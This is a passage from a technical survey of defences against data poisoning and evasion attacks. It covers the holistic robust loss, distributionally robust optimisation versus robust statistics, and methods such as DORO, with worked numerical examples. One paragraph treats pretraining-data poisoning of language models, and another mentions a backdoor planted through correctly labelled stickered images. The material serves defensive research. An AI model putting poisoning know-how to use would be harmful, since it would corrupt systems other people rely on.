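Defences that reduce the influence of unusual training examples also tend to reduce what a model can learn from legitimate ones. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses this for kernel ridge regression, a standard mathematical model of very wide networks. The poison is a cluster of nearly identical examples with the wrong label, and the defence penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. AT does something closely related, since for a small perturbation of length ε

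maximum of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(θ, x, y) + ε · |∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)|

The penalty weakens the poison by making the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. It also lowers the model's effective degrees of freedom, which measure how flexibly it can fit data:

df(κ) = tr[K(K + λI + κG)⁻¹]

K contains the similarities between training examples, λ is the usual regularisation, G contains the gradients, and κ is the strength of the penalty. Raising κ always lowers df and increases the training error.

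The theorem alone does not prove that safety reduces accuracy, because a model that fits its training data less well can be just as accurate in use, especially if some of the data are poisoned. But in Granziol's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties consistently lowered test accuracy. The penalty worked much better when combined with random cropping and flipping of the training images, which did little against the poison by themselves.

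The same analysis shows that poisoned examples may be hard to spot, so filtering may not avoid this drawback. A successful poison can visibly change how sharply the loss curves around an input. But if the network's internal features for the trigger image and the poisoned examples are nearly identical, this change almost vanishes while the poison keeps its full effect.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study a different harm, the damage to a language model's general quality. When they pretrained models on partly corrupted text, perplexity on clean text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose roughly as α^a, where α is the poisoned fraction and a is not a whole number. This is surprising because in a smooth problem a small amount of poison should cause damage proportional to α², so cutting the poison to a quarter would cut the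 damage to a sixteenth.

The proposed explanation involves rare but informative examples. If training cuts off extreme values at a threshold, lowering the threshold reduces the poison's influence but also discards more of the information in rare clean examples. The best threshold balances these two effects and depends on α. Because of this tradeoff, the damage falls more slowly than α² as the poison decreases.

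Statistical error also reduces the benefit of removing poison in a regression problem that Halder and colleagues can solve exactly. The probability of a value above t is t^(−q), so extreme values are rarer when q is larger. With ample data, the damage at the best threshold is proportional to α^(2 − 2/q). When the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, the damage is proportional to α^(q/(q + 2)). For q = 4, cutting the poison to a quarter reduces the damage to an eighth in the first case but only to about 40% in the second.

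## One training objective for all three sources

The holistic robust (HR) loss replaces separate defences with a single upper estimate of a deployed model's loss that allows for evasion, poisoning and sampling error together. Bennouna and Van Parys introduced it for general decision problems, such as choosing a share portfolio, and Bennouna and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. The HR loss combines the inflated loss from adversarial training (AT) with two measures of how far apart distributions are.

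### Minimising the worst expected loss

Ordinary training treats the sample Dₙ as if it were the distribution the model will meet in use. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) assumes only that this distribution lies somewhere in an ambiguity set U, a set of distributions near the observed data. It then solves

minimise over θ: maximum over D′ in U of E_D′[ℓ(θ, z)]

where E_D′ is the average under D′. If U contains D_test, the maximum can't be lower than the model's expected loss in use, so training pushes down a ceiling on the number developers care about.

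U is hard to choose. If it is too small, it may leave out D_test. If it contained every distribution, the maximum would be the loss on the worst possible example, and the data would have no influence on training. A good set contains the distributions that could have produced Dₙ through corruption and sampling error, and few others.

AT is already a form of DRO. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that results from moving each training example within the permitted set N. This ambiguity set does not account for sampling error, so DRO alone does not prevent robust overfitting.

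### What each distance can and cannot see

Most ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every distribution within a given distance of Dₙ. The kind of distance determines which errors the ball covers.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z))

The KL divergence suits sampling error because it measures how rare a misleading sample is. If n examples come from Q, the probability that they look like P is roughly e^(−n·KL(P‖Q)). Suppose ships and trucks are equally common, but 55% of a sample of 1,000 photographs show ships. The divergence is 0.005, and the probability of drawing at least that many ships is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

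However, KL compares probabilities point by point and ignores the distance between points. If an image has positive probability under P but zero under Q, the divergence is infinite, even if Q gives a high probability to an almost identical image. Brightening every photograph by one level is enough to cause this. No KL ball around a finite sample can contain a continuous distribution, because such a distribution gives every individual image zero probability. Bennouna and Van Parys note that on clean data the worst loss over the ball is still an upper bound on the true loss with high probability, but with noisy data it can be far too low. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, likewise conclude that divergences of this kind cannot by themselves defend against evasion, because an attacker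 creates inputs that were not in the data.

Optimal transport measures the distance between two distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The best-known version, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the probability travels under the plan that minimizes that average. By this measure, brightening every photograph by one level is a small change, but sampling error is a large one. To correct the sample with too many ships, 5% of the probability has to move from ships to trucks. If every truck differs from every ship by at least 200 levels at some pixel, the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.05 × 200 = 10. A ball of that radius also contains distributions in which every image has moved by 10 levels, more than the usual evasion limit of 8. To allow for an unlucky sample, developers would therefore have to train against a stronger evasion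 attack than they expect.

Total variation between two distributions is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other, no matter how far it moves. It suits poisoning because replacing 1% of the examples changes it by at most 0.01. But slight noise in every image can raise it to 1, its maximum.

To handle evasion and poisoning together, Bennouna and Van Parys use a distance that ignores moves within N and counts all others equally:

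LP_N(P, Q) = minimum over plans γ of the probability, under γ, that z′ − z lies outside N

A plan γ moves each portion of probability from a point z in P to a point z′ in Q. LP stands for Lévy–Prokhorov. The classical Lévy–Prokhorov metric uses one number to limit both how far probability may move and what share of it may move farther. Using two separate numbers makes it possible to limit changes to 8 levels per pixel while allowing up to 1% of the data to exceed that limit.

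A small example shows how the four distances differ. Let P put equal weight on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and let Q put equal weight on 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 9. Four points have moved by 0.1 and one has moved by 4. N allows moves of up to 0.2.

| Distance | Value | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | infinite | Q gives no probability to any point of P |
| Total variation | 1 | every point has moved |
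| Wasserstein | 0.88 | average of four moves of 0.1 and one of 4 |
| LP_N | 0.2 | one point in five moved further than N allows |

Only LP_N distinguishes the slight noise from the single outlier. The set of distributions with LP_N(Dₙ, D′) ≤ α therefore covers exactly the two kinds of corruption, small changes to all the data and arbitrary changes to a fraction α of it.

LP_N with α = 0.05 could also cover the excess of ships, but it would let the adversary put 5% of the probability on the worst possible image, whether or not the sample contains anything like it. A KL ball wide enough for the same imbalance, with radius 0.005, permits only about 0.5% on images that the sample lacks. The KL limit is lower because it accounts for the fact that events common in reality are unlikely to be absent from a large sample.

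### Working back from the data

The HR ambiguity set uses both distances, one after the other. It contains every distribution D′_test for which some intermediate distribution D′ satisfies

LP_N(Dₙ, D′) ≤ α and KL(D′‖D′_test) ≤ r

The HR loss of a model θ is its highest expected loss over this set.

The two conditions work backward from the developers' data, Dₙ, which may contain poisoned examples. The first condition covers the samples they might have held without interference, allowing for a share α of replaced examples and for perturbations in N. The second covers the distributions that could plausibly have produced such a sample. Bennouna and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the HR loss is an upper bound on the loss in deployment when the real corruption stays strictly inside these limits.

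N does not have to go in the second stage, even though in practice evasion happens after sampling, at test time. Perturbing a distribution and then sampling from it produces the same kinds of data as sampling first and then perturbing the sample, and Bennouna and colleagues prove that both orders give the same worst-case loss.

The transport stage also fixes the main defect of KL, which is that a continuous distribution is infinitely far from the data. Letting examples shift slightly before the KL condition applies makes the distance finite. This works only if the attackers leave a small part of N and α unused, so the corruption must be strictly inside the limits.

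Setting some of the parameters to zero gives older methods. N = {0} means that no perturbation is permitted.

| N | α | r | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {0} | 0 | 0 | Ordinary training |
| larger than {0} | 0 | 0 | AT |
| {0} | above 0 | 0 | Total-variation DRO |
| {0} | 0 | above 0 | KL-DRO |
| larger than {0} | 0 | above 0 | KL-DRO applied to inflated losses |

Bennouna and colleagues used the last combination in their experiment on robust overfitting, because that experiment had no poisoned data.

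Linear models give a sense of what the parameters do. In linear regression with the loss |θ·x − y| and input perturbations of length up to ε, the inflated loss is exactly |θ·x − y| + ε|θ|. Protection against evasion then amounts to a penalty on large coefficients, close to the long-established method of ridge regression. When r is small, protection against sampling error is roughly a penalty on how much the loss varies between examples:

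KL-DRO loss ≈ average loss + √(2r · variance of the loss)

If two models have the same average loss, the one with similar loss on every example is safer than the one that does very well on most examples and badly on a few, since a new sample may contain more of the examples that the second model handles badly.

### How the adversary would spend its poison

The HR loss is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, many of them continuous, but Bennouna and Van Parys show that it's easy to compute once the inflated losses are known. Let L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ Lₙ be the inflated losses of the training examples in increasing order, and let M be the model's highest loss on any possible example. With r = 0, and αn a whole number, the HR loss is

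(1/n) · (sum of all Lᵢ except the αn lowest) + α · M

The adversary removes the share α of examples with the lowest inflated losses and puts examples with the worst possible loss in their place. Replacing an example of loss Lᵢ raises the total by M − Lᵢ, so replacing the easiest examples raises it most. (If αn is not a whole number, the adversary removes part of the weight of one more example.)

This adversary removes easy examples, although poisoned data are usually thought of as strange or difficult. The calculation starts from data that somebody may already have poisoned, so an easy example might have been planted. In the worst case, every planted example replaced one that the model would have got badly wrong.

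Suppose that five training images have inflated losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5, and that the worst possible loss is 3. The AT loss is the plain average:

(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5)/5 = 0.60

With α = 0.2, the adversary may replace one image in five. It removes the image with loss 0.1 and substitutes one with loss 3:

(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 3)/5 = 1.18

Allowing for a single poisoned image nearly doubles the estimate, and more than half of the total now comes from an unseen image. The estimate is therefore sensitive to M, and would be 2.58 if M were 10. The theory requires M to be finite, but for neural networks it can be large. The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. To describe label flipping, the possible examples must include mislabelled photographs, so a network that gives the wrong class a probability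 of one in a million has an M of at least 13.8. The exact HR loss thus penalises extreme confidence on any input, even where the training data give no reason for doubt.

### Adding the allowance for sampling error

For r above zero, the worst distribution takes the five losses that remain after the poisoning step and changes their weights. Let qᵢ be the weights after poisoning, which here are 0.2 each on the losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 3. The adversary looks for new weights pᵢ that maximise Σ pᵢLᵢ while keeping Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) at or below r. The solution takes three steps:

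1. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the best weights have the form pᵢ = λqᵢ/(t − Lᵢ) for some numbers λ and t. The closer a loss is to t, the more weight it receives.
2. Putting these weights into the KL limit gives λ = e^(−r) · exp(Σ qᵢ log(t − Lᵢ)), which is e^(−r) times the geometric mean of the gaps t − Lᵢ.
3. Step 1 implies that pᵢ(t − Lᵢ) = λqᵢ. Adding this up over all i gives t − Σ pᵢLᵢ = λ, so the worst expected loss is t − λ.

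Only t is still unknown. It has to make the weights add up to 1, and the value that does so also minimises t − λ. This gives the dual formula of Bennouna and Van Parys:

HR loss = minimum over t ≥ M of [ t − e^(−r) · exp(Σ qᵢ log(t − Lᵢ)) ]

With r = 0.05, the factor e^(−r) is 0.951. At t = 4, the gaps are 3.8, 3.6, 3.2, 2.5 and 1, with a geometric mean of 2.558, so the bracket equals 4 − 0.951 × 2.558 ≈ 1.57. At t = 6 it is about 1.534. The minimum, about 1.526 at t ≈ 5.19, is the HR loss of the five images, compared with 1.18 without the allowance for sampling error and 0.60 for AT. A computer can find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval, because the best t always lies between M and a known upper limit, here about 38.5.

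The new weights on the five losses, ordered from the lowest loss to the highest, are 14.7%, 15.3%, 16.7%, 19.9% and 33.5%. Under this distribution, examples with the worst possible loss make up a third of all cases, though the poisoner replaced only a fifth of the sample. This is possible because the poisoner in this model acts after sampling. Hard cases could make up a third of the true distribution but, by bad luck, only a fifth of the original sample, and the poisoner could then have replaced all of them.

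The two allowances add more to the loss together than they do separately. With r = 0.05 and no poisoning, the HR loss of the original five images is 0.78, of which sampling error adds 0.18. After poisoning, sampling error adds 0.35. Under the variance approximation, this increase occurs because replacing a low-loss image with a very high-loss one raises the standard deviation of the losses from 0.51 to 1.01. Calculating the margins for poisoning and sampling error separately and adding them would give a loss of 1.36, which is below the joint worst case.

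The order of poisoning and sampling also matters. Bennouna and Van Parys describe a weaker, "oblivious" adversary who corrupts the source before anyone samples from it. This reverses the two stages of the ambiguity set, so the KL condition comes first. With the same five losses and parameters, the worst expected loss falls from 1.53 to 1.35, and the share of examples with the worst possible loss falls from 33.5% to 22%. Someone who alters a web page before a random crawl fits the oblivious model, while a contractor who sees the finished dataset and picks which examples to replace fits the stronger one.

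### A weighting problem that a computer can solve

For training, Bennouna and colleagues use an equivalent form that gives the weights directly. The HR loss is the solution of

maximise Σ pᵢLᵢ + p₀M

over non-negative numbers p, q and s, subject to

- qᵢ + sᵢ = 1/n for every training example i, with Σ sᵢ ≤ α
- q₀ + Σ qᵢ = 1 and p₀ + Σ pᵢ = 1
- q₀ log(q₀/p₀) + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ r

Here sᵢ is the weight that the adversary takes from example i. The weights q describe the sample that might have existed without poison, and p describes the worst distribution that could have produced it. Index 0 refers to the hypothetical example with the worst possible loss. In the five-image case, sᵢ is 0.2 for the easiest image and zero for the others, and p₀ is 0.335.

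This is a convex problem whose size grows linearly with n, and standard solvers handle it well. The network's architecture and the number of pixels do not appear in it, because the inflated losses already account for them. In effect, the HR loss is the AT loss with unequal weights and one extra term. Wasserstein DRO is often harder to compute, since exact solutions usually need restrictive conditions on the loss function.

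Each training step then needs only one more operation than AT:

1. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) on every image in the minibatch, the small group of examples that one update uses.
2. Record the loss at each perturbed image as an estimate of its inflated loss, and use the largest of these as an estimate of M.
3. Solve the weighting problem for the minibatch.
4. Multiply the gradient of each perturbed image's loss by its weight, add the gradient for the worst image times p₀, and update the network.

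Step 4 treats the weights as fixed when it computes the gradient. Danskin's theorem, which also underlies AT, justifies this if the weights solve the problem exactly.

The code package *Holistic Robust Neural Networks* requires very little change to an ordinary training program. The developer asks for the loss of each example instead of the average and passes the model to the package, which returns the HR loss. The package supports limits on the overall length of a perturbation and on the change to each pixel. For software other than PyTorch, it supplies only the weights.

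### Three approximations that all err on the low side

The procedure underestimates the true HR loss. PGD may miss the worst perturbation of an image, so the inflated losses can be too small. The largest loss in a minibatch can't exceed M and may be far below it.

The third approximation is the use of minibatches. The limit α applies within each minibatch, so the adversary has to spread its replacements evenly. With the full dataset, it could concentrate them on the easiest examples anywhere. A similar restriction applies to r. Because the two distances are convex, the average HR loss over equal-sized minibatches is never higher than the HR loss of the whole dataset, if both use the same M.

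The estimate of M, the worst possible loss, can matter most. If the five images above form a minibatch, the algorithm uses 1.5 instead of 3 for M, and the HR loss with α = 0.2 and r = 0.05 is about 1.05 instead of 1.53. The proof that the loss in deployment stays below the HR loss applies to the exact HR loss, so a low estimate during training does not guarantee a low loss in deployment.

The approximation may still help training. The true worst case could be a bizarre mislabelled image, and lowering the network's loss on it might teach it nothing useful about photographs. Using the hardest image in the minibatch instead keeps the training data realistic, but gives that image a lot of influence. In the same minibatch, the hardest image receives about 55% of the total weight (its own share plus p₀), compared with 20% in AT, and the easiest image receives none.

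### The extra time per epoch

Bennouna and colleagues timed ordinary training, AT with PGD and HR training on four combinations of network and dataset. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The times are in minutes per epoch:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | AT | HR | Increase over AT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.30 | 364% |
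| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3.39 | 6.06 | 6.36 | 5% |
| EfficientNet, Tiny ImageNet | 7.65 | 39.59 | 40.87 | 3% |

PGD takes up almost all the training time on the larger networks, and AT needs it anyway. The researchers explain that the weighting problem depends only on minibatch size, so its share of the time becomes negligible as networks grow. The timings generally support this, but HR training added a minute per epoch on MNIST and only nine seconds on CIFAR-10, which has almost as many images. Something other than the number of examples must also have affected the timings.

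The table leaves out the time needed to choose the parameters, which developers have to do by comparing several settings on validation data. In their experiments on combined threats, Bennouna and colleagues tried four values for each of the three HR parameters, or 64 combinations, but only four settings for AT. At the CIFAR-10 speeds above and with equal numbers of epochs, the full HR search would take about 17 times as long as the AT search. A developer who knows one of the limits in advance can cut the HR search to 16 combinations.

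### Other combinations of reweighting and transport

Bennouna and Van Parys present the HR loss as one instance of a recipe that combines a divergence such as KL, to handle sampling error, with a transport distance, to handle corruption. Other choices suit other threats. For example, the Wasserstein distance could replace LP_N when only the attacker's average perturbation across inputs is limited, though the resulting loss might be harder to compute.

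Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, developed a similar combination for AT. Their distance is the cheapest way to turn P into Q in two steps:

D^c(Q‖P) = minimum over η of [ D(η‖P) + C(η, Q) ]

The first term is the cost, in KL or another divergence, of reweighting the data to get an intermediate distribution η. The second is the cost of transporting η to Q. One budget covers both, so an adversary that perturbs images less can reweight them more. The HR set has separate limits, which makes it easier to state what each parameter protects against. When D is KL, with a budget r, the worst expected loss is

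minimum over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ log E(exp(L_λ/λ)) ]

where E is the average over the training data and L_λ is the highest value of the loss minus λ times the transport cost of the perturbation. The exponential makes the most vulnerable examples count most.

If the transport cost is zero inside N and infinite outside it, L_λ is the inflated loss, and the method closely resembles HR training with α = 0. On the five original losses with a budget of 0.05, the formula gives 0.77, while the HR loss is 0.78. They differ slightly because the two methods use KL in opposite directions. The HR version can give some probability to examples unlike any in the data, while this method can only reweight the perturbed training examples. The formula has no separate allowance for poison.

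Birrell and Shen analyse softer transport costs that allow perturbations outside N but penalise them, so that training also covers an especially damaging image just outside the usual limit. They prove that, with enough clean data, the worst-case loss computed from the sample approaches the one computed from the true distribution, both for transport alone and for transport combined with reweighting. Birrell and Ebrahimi report that adding the reweighting step to existing forms of AT improved results under AutoAttack by about 2% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with slightly more computation.

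Of the alternatives they compare, "smoothed" divergences are closest in structure to the HR loss. These measure the smallest divergence from any distribution within a given transport distance of the data. The HR set has this form, with LP_N as the transport distance and KL as the divergence. Sinkhorn DRO differs because it applies a KL-type penalty to the transport plan, which spreads out the worst-case distribution instead of leaving it concentrated on a few points.

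The HR set uses KL to add distributions that transport alone would miss, but KL can also be used to remove distributions from a set. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), which concerns planning under uncertainty, does this by combining KL and the Wasserstein distance into a single weighted measure. A pure Wasserstein ball can make very rare disasters look many times more likely than they are, which leads to overcautious plans, and the KL term limits this exaggeration. Adding KL to a transport method can therefore make it more cautious if a distribution may use the two allowances in turn, or less cautious if it has to stay close to the data by both measures at once.

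*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) is even more general. It combines elementary ambiguity sets, which may be Wasserstein balls, balls in KL or a related divergence, or sets defined by means and covariances.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), which deals with poisoned data, proposes two conditions for such methods. They should reduce to standard DRO when the training data contain no outliers, and to standard outlier-robust learning when the training and test distributions differ only by contamination. The HR loss meets the first condition, since α = 0 leaves a standard DRO problem, but it does not meet the second in the usual sense. With N = {0} and r = 0 it becomes total-variation DRO, which takes weight away from the examples with the lowest loss, while outlier-robust methods generally take it from those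 that look most like outliers.

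## Whether to emphasise or discard high-loss training points

The HR loss guards against poisoning by reducing the weight of the training examples with the lowest loss. Classical robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data, does roughly the opposite and reduces the weight of the examples that fit worst. A photograph of a truck mislabelled "ship" and a correctly labelled photograph of a very unusual ship can have the same loss, in which case a rule based on loss alone must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them.

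### Two arguments about the same high loss

The argument for emphasising high-loss examples runs as follows:

1. Developers want a low loss on the data the model will meet in use, which may differ from the training sample.
2. Hard cases may be more common in use than in the sample, through bad luck, a change in the population, or a poisoner who replaced some of them.
3. High-loss training examples are the best available evidence of what those hard cases look like.
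4. Training should therefore give them more than their equal share of the weight.

The argument for discarding them starts from contamination:

1. Developers want a low loss on the clean distribution, but a share α of the training examples did not come from it.
2. Corrupted examples tend to contradict clean ones, so a model that fits the clean ones has a high loss on the corrupted ones.
3. The examples with the highest loss therefore include a larger share of corrupted ones than the dataset as a whole.
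4. Training should therefore give them little weight or none.

Each conclusion follows from its premises, but those premises can be false. If wrong labels cause most of the high losses, a high loss is poor evidence that an example is a hard case. Corrupted examples can also have low loss. The stickered, correctly labelled images of Weng and colleagues are easy to fit, so discarding high-loss examples would leave the backdoor they create in place.

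Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the disagreement to timing. DRO prepares for a change that happens after the developers have chosen θ, so they must expect the worst. Robust statistics deals with contamination that has already happened. The adversary can no longer respond to θ, and the data contain evidence of what the adversary did. The developers can therefore try to undo the damage, which leads to an optimistic rule that takes a minimum over distributions where DRO takes a maximum:

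minimise over θ: minimum over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)]

Here R is a set of distributions the data might have had before contamination. On this view, developers should be pessimistic about evasion and optimistic about poisoning, whereas the HR loss is pessimistic about both. But even though poisoning comes first, there is no guarantee that anyone can recognise it afterwards.

### Ten buses

Suppose a model predicts bus delays with a single number θ. Of the ten buses in the training data, nine arrived on time and one was ten minutes late. Delays always lie between 0 and 10 minutes, the loss is (θ − delay)², and one record in ten may be false (α = 0.1).

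Trimming looks for the θ and the one discarded record that together give the lowest loss. It discards the late bus and predicts 0. Ordinary training predicts the mean, which is 1. The HR loss, with no allowance for perturbations or sampling error, replaces one punctual bus with the worst possible one. For any θ below 5 that is another bus ten minutes late, so the objective is

0.8θ² + 0.2(10 − θ)²

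which is lowest at θ = 2. A delay of ten minutes thus has a weight of 0 under trimming, 0.1 in ordinary training and 0.2 under the HR loss.

Three histories could have produced these records. The late bus may be an invention, all ten records may be true, or a poisoner may have replaced a second late bus with a punctual one. If the clean records represent future buses exactly, the test losses are:

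| Rule | Prediction | Late bus invented | All records true | Second late bus erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimming | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| HR loss | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

Trimming does best when the record of the late bus is false, and the HR loss does best when late buses are more common than they are in the data. The data are identical in all three cases, so it is impossible to choose the right rule from the data alone.

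The HR loss has the lowest worst case, 16, but much of that loss is unavoidable. The best possible predictions for the three histories have losses of 0, 9 and 16. Trimming and the HR loss can each exceed the best possible loss by 4, while ordinary training never exceeds it by more than 1. Developers who care about avoidable loss rather than total loss have a reason to prefer ordinary training here.

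### What removal has to assume

Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge that their treatment of poisoning "runs counter to the general strategy of robust methods", which is to identify the corrupted points and suppress their influence. They argue that this strategy is sound only under structural conditions on the clean distribution, such as normality or bounded variance. They impose no such conditions, so in their setting no point counts as an outlier.

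A theorem by Bennouna and Van Parys supports the reply. They prove that no method can give a smaller upper bound on the loss in use than theirs if the bound must hold for every clean distribution that α and N allow. In the bus example, at θ = 2, any bound below 16 would fail if there had been a second late bus. However, the theorem does not show that minimising the smallest valid bound gives the lowest test loss.

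Adding a structural condition changes the answer. Suppose the developers know that clean delays have a standard deviation of at most one minute. The ten records have a standard deviation of 3, and changing one of the zeros could not bring it much below 3. The late-bus record must therefore be false, and the true delay can be at most 3.3 minutes, so the clean mean lies between 0 and 0.33. Trimming gives a loss at most 0.11 above the best possible, while using the HR loss gives one at least 2.8 above it.

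The HR loss also requires assuming that the worst possible loss, M, is finite. If delays can reach 100 minutes, it predicts a 10-minute delay from the same ten records, although nine of the buses were on time.

Blanchet and colleagues give a case in which optimism is provably the best policy. The task is to estimate the mean of d-dimensional data whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They restrict R to "resilient" distributions, whose mean hardly moves when somebody deletes a small share of the probability. With probability at least 1 − 3η, the error of the optimistic rule is at most a constant times

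σ · [α√log(1/α) + √((d + log(1/η))/n)]

where σ measures the spread of the clean data. The first term is the cost of contamination, which more data cannot reduce, and the second is sampling error. No estimator can improve on how this error depends on α, d and n. A practical drawback is that optimistic problems are usually non-convex even when the original loss is convex, while the pessimistic treatment of poisoning preserves convexity.

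### Discarding the worst points and emphasising the next worst

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two rules. The goal is a model that works well for every group in a population, including small groups that the training data do not identify. A common DRO approach minimises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction g of examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least a fraction g of the examples, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR.

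Zhai and colleagues found that outliers make DRO less accurate and less stable. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but both forms of DRO did much worse.

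Their remedy assumes that the training distribution is a mixture, (1 − α)P + αP̃, of the clean distribution P and an arbitrary distribution P̃. The DORO loss is

minimum over P′ of the DRO loss of θ on P′

where P′ may be any distribution left after removing a share α of the training data. The inner minimum is optimistic about contamination, and the DRO loss is pessimistic about which groups will matter. In each batch, the algorithm discards the share α with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.01 and g = 0.1, it discards the worst 10 and trains on the next 99.

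If the clean loss has a bounded moment of order 2k, the trained model's CVaR on clean data exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times α^(1 − 1/(2k)). For k = 1 the bound is proportional to √α, so cutting contamination to a quarter halves it. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate under this assumption.

They also bound the loss of the worst group by the larger of two quantities, three times the DORO loss and

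(3σ/g) · √(α/(1 − α))

where σ² limits the average squared loss. This bound can be too weak to be useful. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the data are noise. The second quantity is then 26.6σ. But the limit on the average squared loss already implies that no group's loss exceeds σ/√g, or 11.2σ.

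The experiments are more encouraging. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. Accuracy on the worst group was:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On CelebA, most of the gain over ordinary training came from emphasising hard examples, and discarding a few of the hardest increased the gain further. On the other two datasets, emphasis alone did slightly worse than ordinary training. All these results depend on choosing the best model with a validation set that identifies the groups, which developers may not have. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a model without group information and found none satisfactory.

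On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group peaked when the algorithm discarded 0.5% of the data and fell when it discarded more. The smallest group is only 0.8% of the data, so discarding slightly more could in principle remove all of it.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar optimistic step to a Bayesian form of DRO by filtering out the fraction α of observations that do worst under its own DRO criterion.

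### Pessimism about plausible distributions only

Developers can also keep the pessimistic objective and exclude implausible distributions from it. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, begin with a Wasserstein distance that ignores the most distant share α of the probability:

W^α(P, Q) = minimum of W(P′, Q) over all P′ within total variation α of P

They then solve

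minimise over θ: maximum of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] over Q in G with W^α(Dₙ, Q) ≤ ρ

The radius ρ covers small shifts, α covers arbitrary corruption, and G contains only distributions that meet a condition such as bounded covariance. In the bus example, if ρ = 0 and G limits the standard deviation to one minute, every distribution the adversary may choose has a mean between 0 and about 0.33. The prediction must fall in the same range, so restricting G makes the result close to trimming even though the objective takes a maximum.

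When G limits the variance in every direction to 1, Nietert and colleagues prove that the trained model's loss on clean data exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

L · (ρ + √(dα))

where L is the steepest rate at which the best model's loss changes with the data. With α = 0.01, √(dα) is 1 for 100-dimensional data and 5.5 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. They show that this dependence on dimension is unavoidable in general. If the loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations, however, k can replace d.

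*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* argues that this approach still handles poisoning the wrong way, because as ρ shrinks to zero it reduces to a variant of CVaR that trains only on the share 1 − α with the highest loss. The paper calls this "the opposite of robust estimation". The criticism is too strong as stated, because the paper omits G, the condition that excludes implausible distributions, from its statement of the problem, though it adds that the tractable version of the method also reduces to CVaR in a limiting case. The objection applies more directly to the HR loss, which has no equivalent of G.

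The paper's own method assigns optimism and pessimism according to timing, as Blanchet and colleagues recommend. It covers linear models with weights w whose loss is convex and changes at a rate of at most ζ. For these, Wasserstein DRO around the clean distribution P is equivalent to

minimise over w: E_P[ℓ(w, z)] + ρζ‖w‖

The penalty covers shifts at test time, but the developers have only poisoned data from which to estimate the first term. At each training step, the algorithm needs an average of the clean inputs, each multiplied by a bounded number that depends on how the loss responds to that example. To estimate this average, it finds the direction in which the multiplied inputs vary most, reduces the weight of the points furthest out in that direction, and repeats. It therefore discards points based on how much they distort the average, not on their loss.

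If the clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the resulting worst-case loss is within a constant times ‖w*‖σζ√α of the optimum, where w* is the best set of weights. This bound grows with dimension only through ‖w*‖, but the number of examples required also grows with dimension. It is the strongest guarantee here for poisoning combined with a shift at test time, but it does not cover neural networks, and it avoids sampling error by assuming a large enough sample.

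### Wasserstein regularisation against poisoning

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, defends against poisoning without emphasising or discarding any point. The method minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + ρ · L(θ)

where L(θ) is the steepest rate at which the loss can change as an example changes. For linear regression, this is again a penalty on large coefficients.

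If a share α of the data comes from a poison distribution Q and the rest from P, the mixture is at most α · W(Q, P) from P in Wasserstein distance. Sampling adds a distance s. If ρ is at least s + α · W(Q, P), the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the training data contains P with high probability, so the regularised loss is an upper bound on the clean loss.

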